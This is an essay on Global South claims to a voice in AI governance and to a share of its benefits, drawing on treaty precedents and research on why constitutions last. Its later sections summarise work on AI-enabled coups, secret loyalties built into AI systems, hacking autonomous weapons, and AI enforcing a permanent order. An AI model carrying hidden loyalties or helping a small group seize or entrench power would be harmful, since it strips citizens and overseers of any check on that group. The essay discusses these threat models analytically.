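Malawi has no frontier AI laboratory to inspect, so the United States and China can agree to slow AI down, or keep racing, without asking its government. Most countries in the Global South are in the same position. The term covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which often disagree and are not a single bloc. Their governments and campaigners make two demands, which speakers often treat as one. They want voice, which is a share in making decisions about AI, and benefit sharing, which means access to AI, its income or its products.

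A country can benefit from AI without having a say in how it is run, or have a say without benefiting. Suppose an American company gives every clinic in Malawi a free AI doctor, and child deaths halve. The company can still change or withdraw the system whenever it likes, and Malawians have no say in the decision. Suppose instead that Malawi gets a vote on a council that licenses training runs. Its vote may count as much as France's, but most Malawian homes have no electricity, and the vote doesn't change that or improve anyone's health.

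Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they keep this claim separate from any right to a say in governing it. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other practitioners for more than three generations. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every manufacturer use the three-point seat belt invented by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Drivers elsewhere had no say in the belt's design, but they hardly needed one. Unlike a seat belt, a superintelligence might make decisions for people, so those who received a fair share of its products could still have a serious complaint if they had no say in governing it.

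### Who asks for what

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Uruguay's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of 134 developing countries. The delegate called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said its governance could not succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shaped it. The group asked for permanent help with skills and institutions, voluntary finance, partnerships and better coordination inside the UN, but did not ask for the power to refuse a frontier system.

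In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, asked for developing countries to have a role in decision-making under UN initiatives, and asserted that every country has a right to benefit from, develop and use AI. At their September 2026 summit they also asked for more senior UN posts for people from developing countries, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

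Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that every state should have a seat in governing AI. At the 2025 BRICS summit, he said that AI must not be a privilege for the few or a tool of manipulation for millionaires (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

India, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, focused on sharing AI's benefits. The summit's declaration holds that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", as quoted in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). It refers to a charter on wider access to AI tools, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes as voluntary and non-binding. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States as a signatory, although the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit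 that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration supports sharing benefits without giving anyone else a say in American decisions.

The African Union's governments endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, which also leans towards development.

| Who | On voice | On benefit | On risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, July 2026 | All countries should help govern AI, with the UN at the centre | Skills, finance, infrastructure and technology transfer | General support for safe and secure AI |
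| African Union, July 2024 | A stronger African part in global AI governance | Computing power, data, skills and investment | Mainly bias, lost jobs, disinformation and harm to African cultures |
| BRICS leaders, July 2025 | A role in decisions under UN initiatives | A right to benefit from, develop and use AI, with support for open-source models | A "prudent approach" to AGI, mainly because a few actors might control it |
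| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | International cooperation that respects sovereignty | Voluntary schemes for sharing tools and applications | Secure and trustworthy AI, with no concrete commitments |

Campaigners are blunter than governments. In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), two civil society networks accuse the AI industry of consolidating the "neocolonial structures of development". The networks want a "CERN for AI", which CADE describes as a public computing facility with research centres in many countries, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries.

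### Who is in the room and who owns the chips

The best-known statistic behind the complaint is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body. The initiatives included the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 states included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven initiatives.

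That count stops in May 2024, and participation has improved since. Every member state could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The New Delhi declaration, from the first such summit in the Global South, had 91 endorsements by the later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Some of those came from international organisations, and more than a hundred countries had not endorsed it. Attendance also costs money, and in April 2026 the Group of 77 had to ask for travel support so that developing countries could send people to the Dialogue.

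The figure of 118 measures participation in the talks, which is different from power over AI. Canada, for example, joined all seven initiatives but cannot stop a training run in Texas.

Computing power is a better guide to who can make such decisions. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). All other countries share the remaining 10%, much of it in Europe and the Gulf. Epoch AI, a research group, gave almost the same shares for May 2025, so the panel's figures may be more than a year old.

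Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Kenya's government could therefore attract a large data centre and still have a company in Seattle decide what runs on it.

Expertise is scarce as well. The panel reports that most states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. This explains why the Group of 77 asks for the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. If a country can vote on whether a model is safe but has no engineers who can test it, it has to rely on someone else's judgment. Help with training engineers would make its vote worth more.

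### Is catastrophe a rich country's worry?

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as moving attention from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Some Africans welcomed this shift. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) presents the summit as a challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier ones, but also reports experts' doubts that its declaration would change much.

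The suspicion behind this has a basis, because countries that already have a technology can use safety rules to keep others from getting it. The BRICS leaders warned against technical standards that shut developing economies out of the market. The Group of 77 has argued that discussions of oversight mean little without technology transfer on favourable terms and better access to finance. On this view, a country whose hospitals lack nurses should not have to wait for cheap medical AI because people in California fear AI systems that do not exist yet.

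Governments and researchers from the Global South have also raised concerns about catastrophic risk. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. The UN panel, whose members include researchers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Nigeria, warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this may lead to catastrophe. If it did, poor countries could suffer more than rich ones. For example, a country with few intensive-care beds would cope badly with an engineered pandemic, wherever it was released.

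A government can also take the danger seriously and still give priority to access. Suppose Kenya's president thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. Nothing he says in Geneva will change what a company does in San Francisco, but he might win cheaper computing power for Kenyan universities, so he asks for that. His diplomats may be silent about extinction because they expect to have little influence over it, and they could start raising it if they had a real say.

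### What each moral argument supports

The moral case for giving the Global South a say in AI starts from its exposure to the risks. If launching an AI system could kill a farmer in Malawi, her objection to bearing that risk is as good as an American's. In his Daily Maverick column *Crossed Wires*, the South African writer Steven Boykey Sidley asks when the rest of the world consented to AI, though he admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot paper. Compensation would not resolve his complaint, which is that someone else made the decision.

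Equal standing is another reason to give countries in the Global South a voice. Kolodny's objection to having superiors applies between countries as well as within them. A country that lives comfortably on another's AI but cannot change the terms is still a dependant. Many of these countries won independence within living memory, after being told that foreign rule would bring them medicine and railways.

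Past extraction is mainly an argument for a share of AI's benefits. Colonial powers took labour, land and minerals, and part of the wealth that now funds AI comes from what they took. But it is hard to decide who owes what. A company founded in 2015 took no part in colonisation, and a government with a historical debt could repay it with roads or vaccines just as well as with AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid some of this difficulty by also pointing to the global economic rules that produce inequality today.

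People in the Global South have a more direct claim where companies used their data and labour. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid such content. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that countries could come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own data. These are good grounds for fair wages and licence fees, but such payments would give little to a community, however poor, whose language hardly appears online.

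Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer two broader grounds. The first, which they call the global tree of knowledge, is that inventors build on learning to which people everywhere have contributed. The second is human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, a clause that Latin American delegates championed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that this second argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. It could oblige a company to provide an AI doctor, but not to give everyone an equal share of a vast fortune.

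### Dictators, dangerous models and delay

Many of the governments making these demands are autocracies, and an autocrat with a seat on an AI council might use it to get better surveillance tools. That does not give Washington a stronger claim to decide for the people he rules. Benefits can bypass a bad government more easily than votes can, since a charity can send money directly to people's phones. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that this raises another problem, because outsiders would be allocating resources inside someone else's country.

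Wide access could also spread dangerous capabilities. The BRICS leaders want open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, nobody could recall the copies. Dennis and colleagues discuss a safer arrangement, "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers and the developer limits what they can do with it. But the developer can also cut them off, so the safer arrangement leaves users less independent. Safety and independence conflict less when a government shares money, electricity or narrow tools such as a program that reads chest X-rays, and it could share those immediately.

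Including more parties would also slow the process. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI project, suggests broad participation in a moratorium on advanced AI but narrow participation in the most sensitive research. That division would be easier to defend in an interim measure than in a settlement, because a settlement is less urgent and its terms last longer.

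### The nuclear bargain

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the countries that had them promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The first half of the bargain has held up fairly well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and inspectors check the civilian programmes of the rest. Many countries have received help with nuclear medicine and power. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have arsenals more than half a century after it took effect.

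The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear countries gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to let it lapse. Countries that promise not to build frontier AI would do better to keep an expiry date on that promise until the other side has delivered what it offered in return.

Frustrated with slow progress on disarmament, 122 countries voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons shameful, as earlier bans did for landmines. So far, it shows that a large majority of countries can agree on a rule without having any power over the countries it targets.

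### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first because they expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators and did not want to pay for more expensive coolants to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

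Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. The developing countries receive the money and have an equal say in how to spend it. If the two groups cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group. A proposal backed by all seven donors but only three recipients would have more than two-thirds of the votes and still fail, because it would lack a majority of the recipients.

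The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion, every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals it first covered. The protocol is the most encouraging of these precedents, but it had advantages that AI lacks. Companies could make substitutes for the chemicals at a tolerable price, and nobody thought a lead in refrigeration technology would decide the balance of power. China and India could also have ruined the effort by staying out.

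### The seabed that belonged to everyone

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the minerals of the deep seabed should belong to all of humanity. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in 1982 and called the seabed the "common heritage of mankind". It provided for an international authority to license mining and share the proceeds, and a company called the Enterprise to mine on humanity's behalf. Private miners would have had to transfer their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms.

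Ronald Reagan's government refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and other industrial countries held back. To bring them in, negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and let small groups of major investors and consumers block decisions. The United States still did not join. By 2025 the International Seabed Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts, but no company had mined commercially under its rules, so it had no mining income to share. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up licences for American companies to mine beyond national waters without the authority's approval.

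Declaring superintelligence the common heritage of humanity would be easy, but the seabed's history suggests that the countries able to build it would then refuse to join the agreement, or would join after removing the most important terms. Pardo had the advantage of making his proposal before anyone was making money from the seabed, whereas AI companies already have investors.

### Indonesia's flu samples

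Poor countries had long sent flu viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO) for free, and companies used them to make vaccines that those countries often could not afford. Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without permission. In early 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples.

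Many scientists were furious, with some reason. Without fresh samples they could not see how the virus was changing, and a pandemic would have killed Indonesians too. But the refusal started negotiations, and in 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework that linked samples to benefits. Vaccine makers that receive the viruses sign contracts promising the WHO a share of their output in a pandemic, typically about a tenth. The industry also pays $28 million a year towards preparedness.

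The framework's promise of vaccines is still untested because there has been no flu pandemic since it began. The framework did not cover COVID-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. The pandemic agreement of May 2025 left the equivalent terms for other dangerous germs to a later annex.

Indonesia succeeded because flu viruses mutate, so the laboratories needed new samples every year. But a country cannot take back the text of its websites once a company has copied it. It can still withhold things that AI companies will need later, such as hospital records, recordings of rarely written languages, minerals, and land and power for data centres. Its strongest leverage might be a promise not to host laboratories that a treaty had shut down elsewhere. However, threatening to host them would risk other people's lives, as Indonesia's critics said Supari did.

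### What people propose to share

Dennis and colleagues sort current proposals by whether they would share resources for building AI (such as public computing facilities), access to finished systems, or money. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests providing access through a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. Markets may provide much of this access on their own, since prices fall quickly and most countries can already use the main chatbots. At early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

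The main proposal for sharing money is the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If AI companies together earned 1% of world output, or about $1.15 trillion a year, and gave a tenth of it to the poorest tenth of humanity, each of those 820 million people would receive about $140 a year. That would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by at least an eighth. The money would help a great deal, but it would hardly make anyone an equal partner in the AI transition.

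Recipients have reason to doubt such promises. In 1970 the UN set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to its nonprofit, then removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A country that closed its own AI programme in exchange for access to someone else's could end up without that access and with no programme of its own.

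### Can benefit buy consent?

Some proposals openly treat benefits as payment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the United States could secure international agreements by offering money or monitored access to its best models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that many treaties look like deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries provide genetic resources in exchange for a share of what others make from them.

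Payment does not invalidate consent. Miners who accept higher wages for dangerous work have still agreed to it, but they could have avoided the danger by turning the job down.

Suppose the government of a country of 20 million people is offered $2 billion a year, or $100 per person, to endorse the launch of a superintelligence that has a 5% risk of killing everyone. If the launch will go ahead whatever the country does, refusing would lose the money without reducing the risk. The government should therefore sign, and it should sign even if the risk is 50%, so we can't tell from its signature whether the country accepts the danger.

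The same payment works better for things the country can withhold. It could sell a promise not to build frontier AI, or permission for inspectors to visit its data centres, and both sides would know what the deal covered. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could still use such deals for coercion. If it threatened to cut off an AI system that the country's hospitals already relied on, the country would have little choice but to agree.

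Consent to the launch would mean something only if a refusal could block it. The ozone fund's voting rule is one way to arrange this. If a launch needed a majority among the countries without frontier laboratories as well as among those with them, the first group could hold out for better safeguards or a larger share. If it eventually agreed, that would be evidence that its governments thought the terms were worth the risk. But a government that kept the $2 billion without spending it on its people would have sold consent that belonged to them.

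## Whether an AI settlement needs legitimacy to last

A government that sells a promise not to build frontier AI may later find that it could earn more by breaking the promise. Its decision would depend partly on money and fear, and partly on whether its officials and voters thought the agreement was fair. The practical argument for legitimacy is that people and states comply for longer, and with less enforcement, when they accept an arrangement as legitimate, whether or not it is. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024), following Beetham, adds that compliance without this acceptance is fragile and depends on constant surveillance and the threat of force.

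### The compliance condition

A party has reason to stay in an arrangement as long as

L + B + pF > G.

B is what the party gains by staying, and G is what it would gain by breaking away. F is what it would lose if punished, and p is the probability of punishment. L is perceived legitimacy, measured by how much the party would give up to keep an arrangement it considers rightful. L is negative if the party resents the arrangement. The condition has to keep holding for everyone who could wreck the arrangement.

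Suppose a treaty limits how powerful an AI its members may train. For one member, staying in is worth $30 billion a year, a secret training project would be worth $60 billion, and sanctions would cost $100 billion.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Benefits plus expected punishment | Gain from breaking away | Legitimacy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 10% | 40 | 60 | More than 20 |
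| Strong enforcement | 60% | 90 | 60 | More than −30 |
| Strong rules, but other members hesitate to punish | 20% | 50 | 60 | More than 10 |
| Strong enforcement, but a new discovery doubles the gain | 60% | 90 | 120 | More than 30 |

Under weak enforcement, the country stays only if it would give up more than $20 billion a year to keep a rule it thinks fair, while under strong enforcement it stays even if it resents the treaty. Few people would value fairness in dollars like this, and some would keep a promise no matter what they lost, but the example shows how acceptance and enforcement can substitute for each other. Benefits can also substitute for either one, as when the Montreal Protocol's fund paid poorer countries' extra costs.

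Strong enforcement depends partly on legitimacy, though. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a country that thinks the treaty is illegitimate will find excuses not to impose them. Inspectors rely on tips from engineers, who are more likely to report a secret project if they think the ban is right.

Under a treaty on superintelligence, nobody may be able to punish a country that has already built one, so F could fall to zero just when G is largest. The other members would have to catch the project before it was finished, when they would depend most on those tips.

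### Obeying the law

The best-known evidence that acceptance produces compliance comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and how likely they thought they were to be caught made little difference. Whether they thought the offence was morally wrong mattered more than either. Tyler also found that people judged the authorities' legitimacy more by whether they had acted fairly than by whether the result was favourable.

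The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that nobody had shown that fair treatment or perceived legitimacy causes people to obey. Law-abiding people may think better of the police, or a stable upbringing may make people both law-abiding and well disposed towards the police. Experiments have not settled the matter. When Australian police followed a courteous script at randomly chosen breath-testing operations, drivers who returned a survey thought better of the police, but a similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. Neither trial tracked whether the drivers broke fewer laws afterwards.

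Chicagoans also gave up very little by not littering, so their answers are weak evidence of how a government would act if it could gain permanent military superiority by cheating.

### Constitutions and peace agreements

Constitutions are a closer comparison, because rulers have much to gain by breaking them and no higher authority enforces them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. Half had ended within 18 years, and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

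Their theory resembles the compliance condition. A president compares the gains from breaking a constitutional limit with the likely resistance. Citizens could usually stop him if they acted together, but anyone who acts alone risks prison. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same definition of a violation, so that each citizen can expect others to object at the same time. This works only if people know and respect the constitution's terms. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, declared a three-year-old constitution void because it would have stopped his re-election, and very few people were ready to defend it.

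Elkins and colleagues tested whether public involvement makes constitutions last longer. Constitutions ratified by voters or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where people learn little from a referendum. Ease of amendment had a much larger effect. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend. This is evidence against trying to make an AI settlement last by making it unchangeable.

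The researchers had no direct measure of who took part in the drafting, so they used rough substitutes, such as whether the country was becoming more democratic at the time. The evidence for that substitute was marginal. Countries whose factions already trust each other may also find it easier to consult the public and to keep a constitution.

Research on civil wars supports the same conclusion. In *Anchoring the Peace*, Nilsson (2012) studied whether peace lasts longer when civil society, such as religious groups, trade unions and women's organisations, has a role in the agreement. According to a summary from the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources, she examined 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and found that the risk of the signatories returning to fighting was 64% lower for the 28 agreements that gave civil society a role. If an agreement would otherwise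 have a 50% chance of failing within five years, a 64% lower yearly risk would reduce that chance to about 22%.

Nilsson controlled for a country's economic development and the length and intensity of the war. But a government willing to let trade unions into the talks may already be more serious about peace. Of the 28 agreements, 22 also included political parties, so it is hard to tell which group made the difference. She also coded inclusion from the texts of the agreements, some of which only promised civil society a role in later steps. Cuhadar and Druckman, in *Let the people speak!*, compare different forms of inclusion across 50 agreements. They build on an earlier study of the same agreements, which found that fair procedure in the negotiations was a key predictor of lasting peace.

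### Orders imposed from outside

If acceptance matters, arrangements that foreigners impose should not last as long. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton examined 42 constitutions that countries adopted under foreign occupation or shortly afterwards. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions. Most ended during the occupation or soon after it, and half of the few that outlived it were gone within two more years. The gap in life expectancy is small mainly because constitutions that nobody imposed do not last long either.

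An outside enforcer can also weaken the order it is protecting. After the Spanish-American War, the United States reserved a right to intervene in Cuba if the island's democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions then had little reason to compromise, because each could hope to bring the Americans in on its own side. If a superintelligence guarded a constitution, every faction might likewise appeal to the machine instead of compromising, and citizens might lose the habit of defending the rules themselves.

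Foreign states have a poor record of creating democracy by replacing another country's leader. Monten and Downes studied 70 such replacements from the twentieth century in *Forced to Be Free?*. According to International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, the countries gained little democracy on average compared with similar countries that foreigners had left alone. Sponsoring elections helped only where conditions were already favourable, as in countries that were rich and fairly homogeneous and had governed themselves before.

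Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks the definition of a case may have shaped this result. The definition requires the removal of a leader, so it excludes interventions that ended civil wars, such as the one that produced the Dayton Accords in Bosnia. Some of those countries later became democracies. The definition also excludes failed attempts, and including them would push the result the other way.

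The study measures democracy, not survival, which is a bigger problem for the practical argument. After a US-backed coup in 1953, the Shah of Iran ruled for another 26 years. Augusto Pinochet, whom Monten and Downes also count as a case, ruled Chile for almost 17. Alexander Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success* (2021), bears more directly on survival. He finds that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely.

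### Why Japan and West Germany held

In February 1946 the American occupation authorities wrote a constitution for Japan in about a week. They presented it to shocked Japanese ministers, who learned that they would have to justify any change. Japan did not amend the constitution in its first 75 years.

Elkins and colleagues think "collusion" describes what happened in Japan better than "imposition". Japanese negotiators removed a clause that would have given all land to the state, and won a second chamber of parliament. A newly elected house debated the draft all summer and made minor changes. The final text was closer to Japan's own constitution of 1889 than to any other constitution in the comparison. Iraq's constitution of 2005 owed far less to American models, yet violence followed it, so foreign authorship cannot be the whole explanation.

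Their main explanation is that Japan's constitution gave the losers a reason to keep it. The left wanted the clause renouncing war, and the right wanted to keep the emperor, whom some of the Allies might otherwise have hanged. From 1955 the conservatives governed almost continuously, but the Socialists won enough seats to block any amendment. Each side disliked part of the bargain and feared that a new one would be worse. In the compliance condition, L may have been low at first, but B was high and G was small.

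Both governments also hid the Americans' part in the drafting, and a Japanese minister told parliament that the text was Japanese, so some of the constitution's early acceptance rested on deception. When the truth came out some years later, conservatives attacked the constitution harder, but by then too many people had a stake in it for them to overturn it.

West Germans had more control over their constitution. In July 1948 the Western Allies told the heads of the German states to convene an assembly to draft it. The Germans agreed, but insisted on calling it a "Basic Law" instead of a constitution, because it was to last only until the whole country could choose freely. State parliaments elected the drafters and later ratified the text. The Allies also had to approve it, and there was no referendum. Germans have since amended it more than sixty times, and in 1990 East Germany's first freely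 elected parliament voted to join West Germany under the Basic Law.

Japan and Germany were already industrialised, had some experience of elections and soon became rich. A benevolent AI settlement could also offer wealth. But the Japanese and the Germans negotiated over their terms, could amend them later, and saw the occupation end. Under a permanent settlement, people could not amend the terms or see the arrangement end, and perhaps could not negotiate over the terms either.

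### Rulers who need no help

The rulers in all these studies, like the ones Beetham studied, needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow against Mikhail Gorbachev's government collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. It describes three dangers. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that is later used throughout the government and the army. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Once armies use many autonomous weapons, such a group might also seize power by hacking enough of them at once.

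A coup is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it depends on 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them does is about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If machines do most of the work and the plotter needs only ten people, the chance is about 82%.

The danger also exists in liberal democracies, which rely on a balance of power in which no official can defeat everyone else. The head of a government AI programme who controls the first superintelligence could refuse an order from Congress to hand it over. If the system can defeat the army, Congress cannot enforce the order, and democracy survives only as long as that official allows it.

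Rulers can start moving in this direction without superintelligence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems already in use under different kinds of government and finds that they can support authoritarian practices in democracies too, even when they are neither advanced nor very accurate. Merging databases, relying too much on automated decisions and leaving gaps in oversight are often enough.

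In the compliance condition, AI that could police, fight and produce without human help would raise p almost to one and reduce G almost to zero, since nobody could break away successfully. L would then hardly matter, and rulers might be able to manufacture it anyway.

### How an order could become permanent

Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died, their successors wanted different things, and officials drifted from their instructions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI could remove these causes of change. In its example, a government with no serious rivals wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the text, and gives it authority over every police and military robot. It also stores copies of the original AI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the government periodically reloads the original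 to check that they still follow the text.

The government might not even need police. According to the essay, people under such a dictatorship would probably endorse it, because most new minds would be artificial and the rulers would have designed them to do so. Their endorsement would keep the peace, but for the reason Bernard Williams gave, it would not be evidence that the order was good.

The order does not have to be permanent at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If it uses each decade in power to halve that yearly risk, it has about a 36% chance of never falling.

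### What could still bring such rulers down

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The technology crosses borders, so rulers cannot keep it to themselves. Machines feel no fear or devotion, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense and may fail in ways that rulers cannot predict or punish. AI will also make workers redundant, which will increase the number of angry citizens.

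The first point holds as long as there are rival powers, but it might not hold for a government that controlled the world's advanced chips. Angry citizens are less of a threat if nobody needs their work, because they can't use strikes to apply pressure. The argument about loyalty is the most serious of the three, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI's aims, and a ruler who replaces his guards with machines could be killed if his engineers get those aims wrong. But if the engineers succeed, the machines' lack of human feelings helps him. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rulers will find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from people, whom others can bribe, frighten or persuade.

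The members of a ruling group would still need to agree among themselves. If five people jointly controlled a superintelligence, each would have to prefer sharing control to trying to take it alone, so the compliance condition would still apply to them. They might need rules they all thought fair, but those rules could ignore the other eight billion people.

There are also ways to preserve the balance of power. One is to develop AI slowly and share it widely, so that no new system can defeat all the older ones together. Fast progress may make this impossible, and sharing AI widely would put dangerous tools in more hands. Another is to build AI that refuses to help anyone take power illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with auditing AI for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. But an AI that resists every attempt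 to change its loyalty to the constitution would also resist people who had found a mistake in it, so protecting democracy this way could also preserve its faults.

### Before, during and after

The practical case for legitimacy therefore depends on when someone makes it. It is strong at present because both building AI and halting it require help from others, who can refuse and are more likely to do so if they think the project is wrong. AI companies need engineers, who can resign, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. They also need electricity, building permits, and chips that can't be made without machines from a single Dutch company. A government that wanted to halt training around the world would need other countries to admit inspectors and enforce sanctions.

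The case that a settlement needs legitimacy to last weakens as AI begins to replace the people rulers and companies rely on. Both still need some human help in this period, but less each year, and that help may come from only a few hundred technicians and officers. Whether those few think an order is lawful becomes very important. This period may also be everyone else's last chance to bargain.

A promise that people extract during the AI transition may not be kept afterwards. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century because the poor would not have believed a promise of better treatment. The elites could have broken that promise once the threat of revolution had passed, whereas the vote changed who held power. A company that needs public support today could promise everyone a say in how its superintelligence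 behaves, then ignore them once it no longer needs their support. To make the promise credible, it would have to give up some control while it still depended on others, for instance through the shared cryptographic keys that Bostrom proposes for data centres.

If a single ruler or a small group ends up with AI that can do everything people used to do for them, the practical case for legitimacy mostly disappears, because they could keep order without anyone's acceptance. The moral case remains, whether one thinks that self-government is part of success or that imposing an order on people wrongs them.

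If several powers have such AI, they will still need agreements with one another, and each will still be able to break away. Legitimacy would still matter in practice between those powers, but not necessarily between them and the people they rule. Forethought's essay suggests that the powers could also bind each other by building all their military and police systems to enforce the same treaty, provided that each could verify what the others' machines were built to do. Any public consultation on the treaty's terms would need to come before it took effect, because afterwards neither the public nor their governments could change it.

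### A tyranny can last

None of this evidence shows that lasting orders are good. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country in the data of Elkins and colleagues, but its government stayed authoritarian through nearly all of them. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 and has passed it on twice. Germany's democratic constitution of 1919, by contrast, had lasted less than fourteen years when Hitler took power.

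The methods that make an order last can also be good or bad in themselves, and measuring only how long it lasts would not show the difference. Japan's constitution lasted because its opponents had something to lose, but a regime could last just as long by making sure nobody could imagine an alternative.

An order's fragility can even be good. If the first people to control superintelligence write a bad charter, everyone living under it has reason to hope that it fails within eighteen years, as half of all constitutions have. A charter that machines enforced perfectly would remove that hope, so people would need much better reasons to trust its authors than they have needed for any constitution so far.
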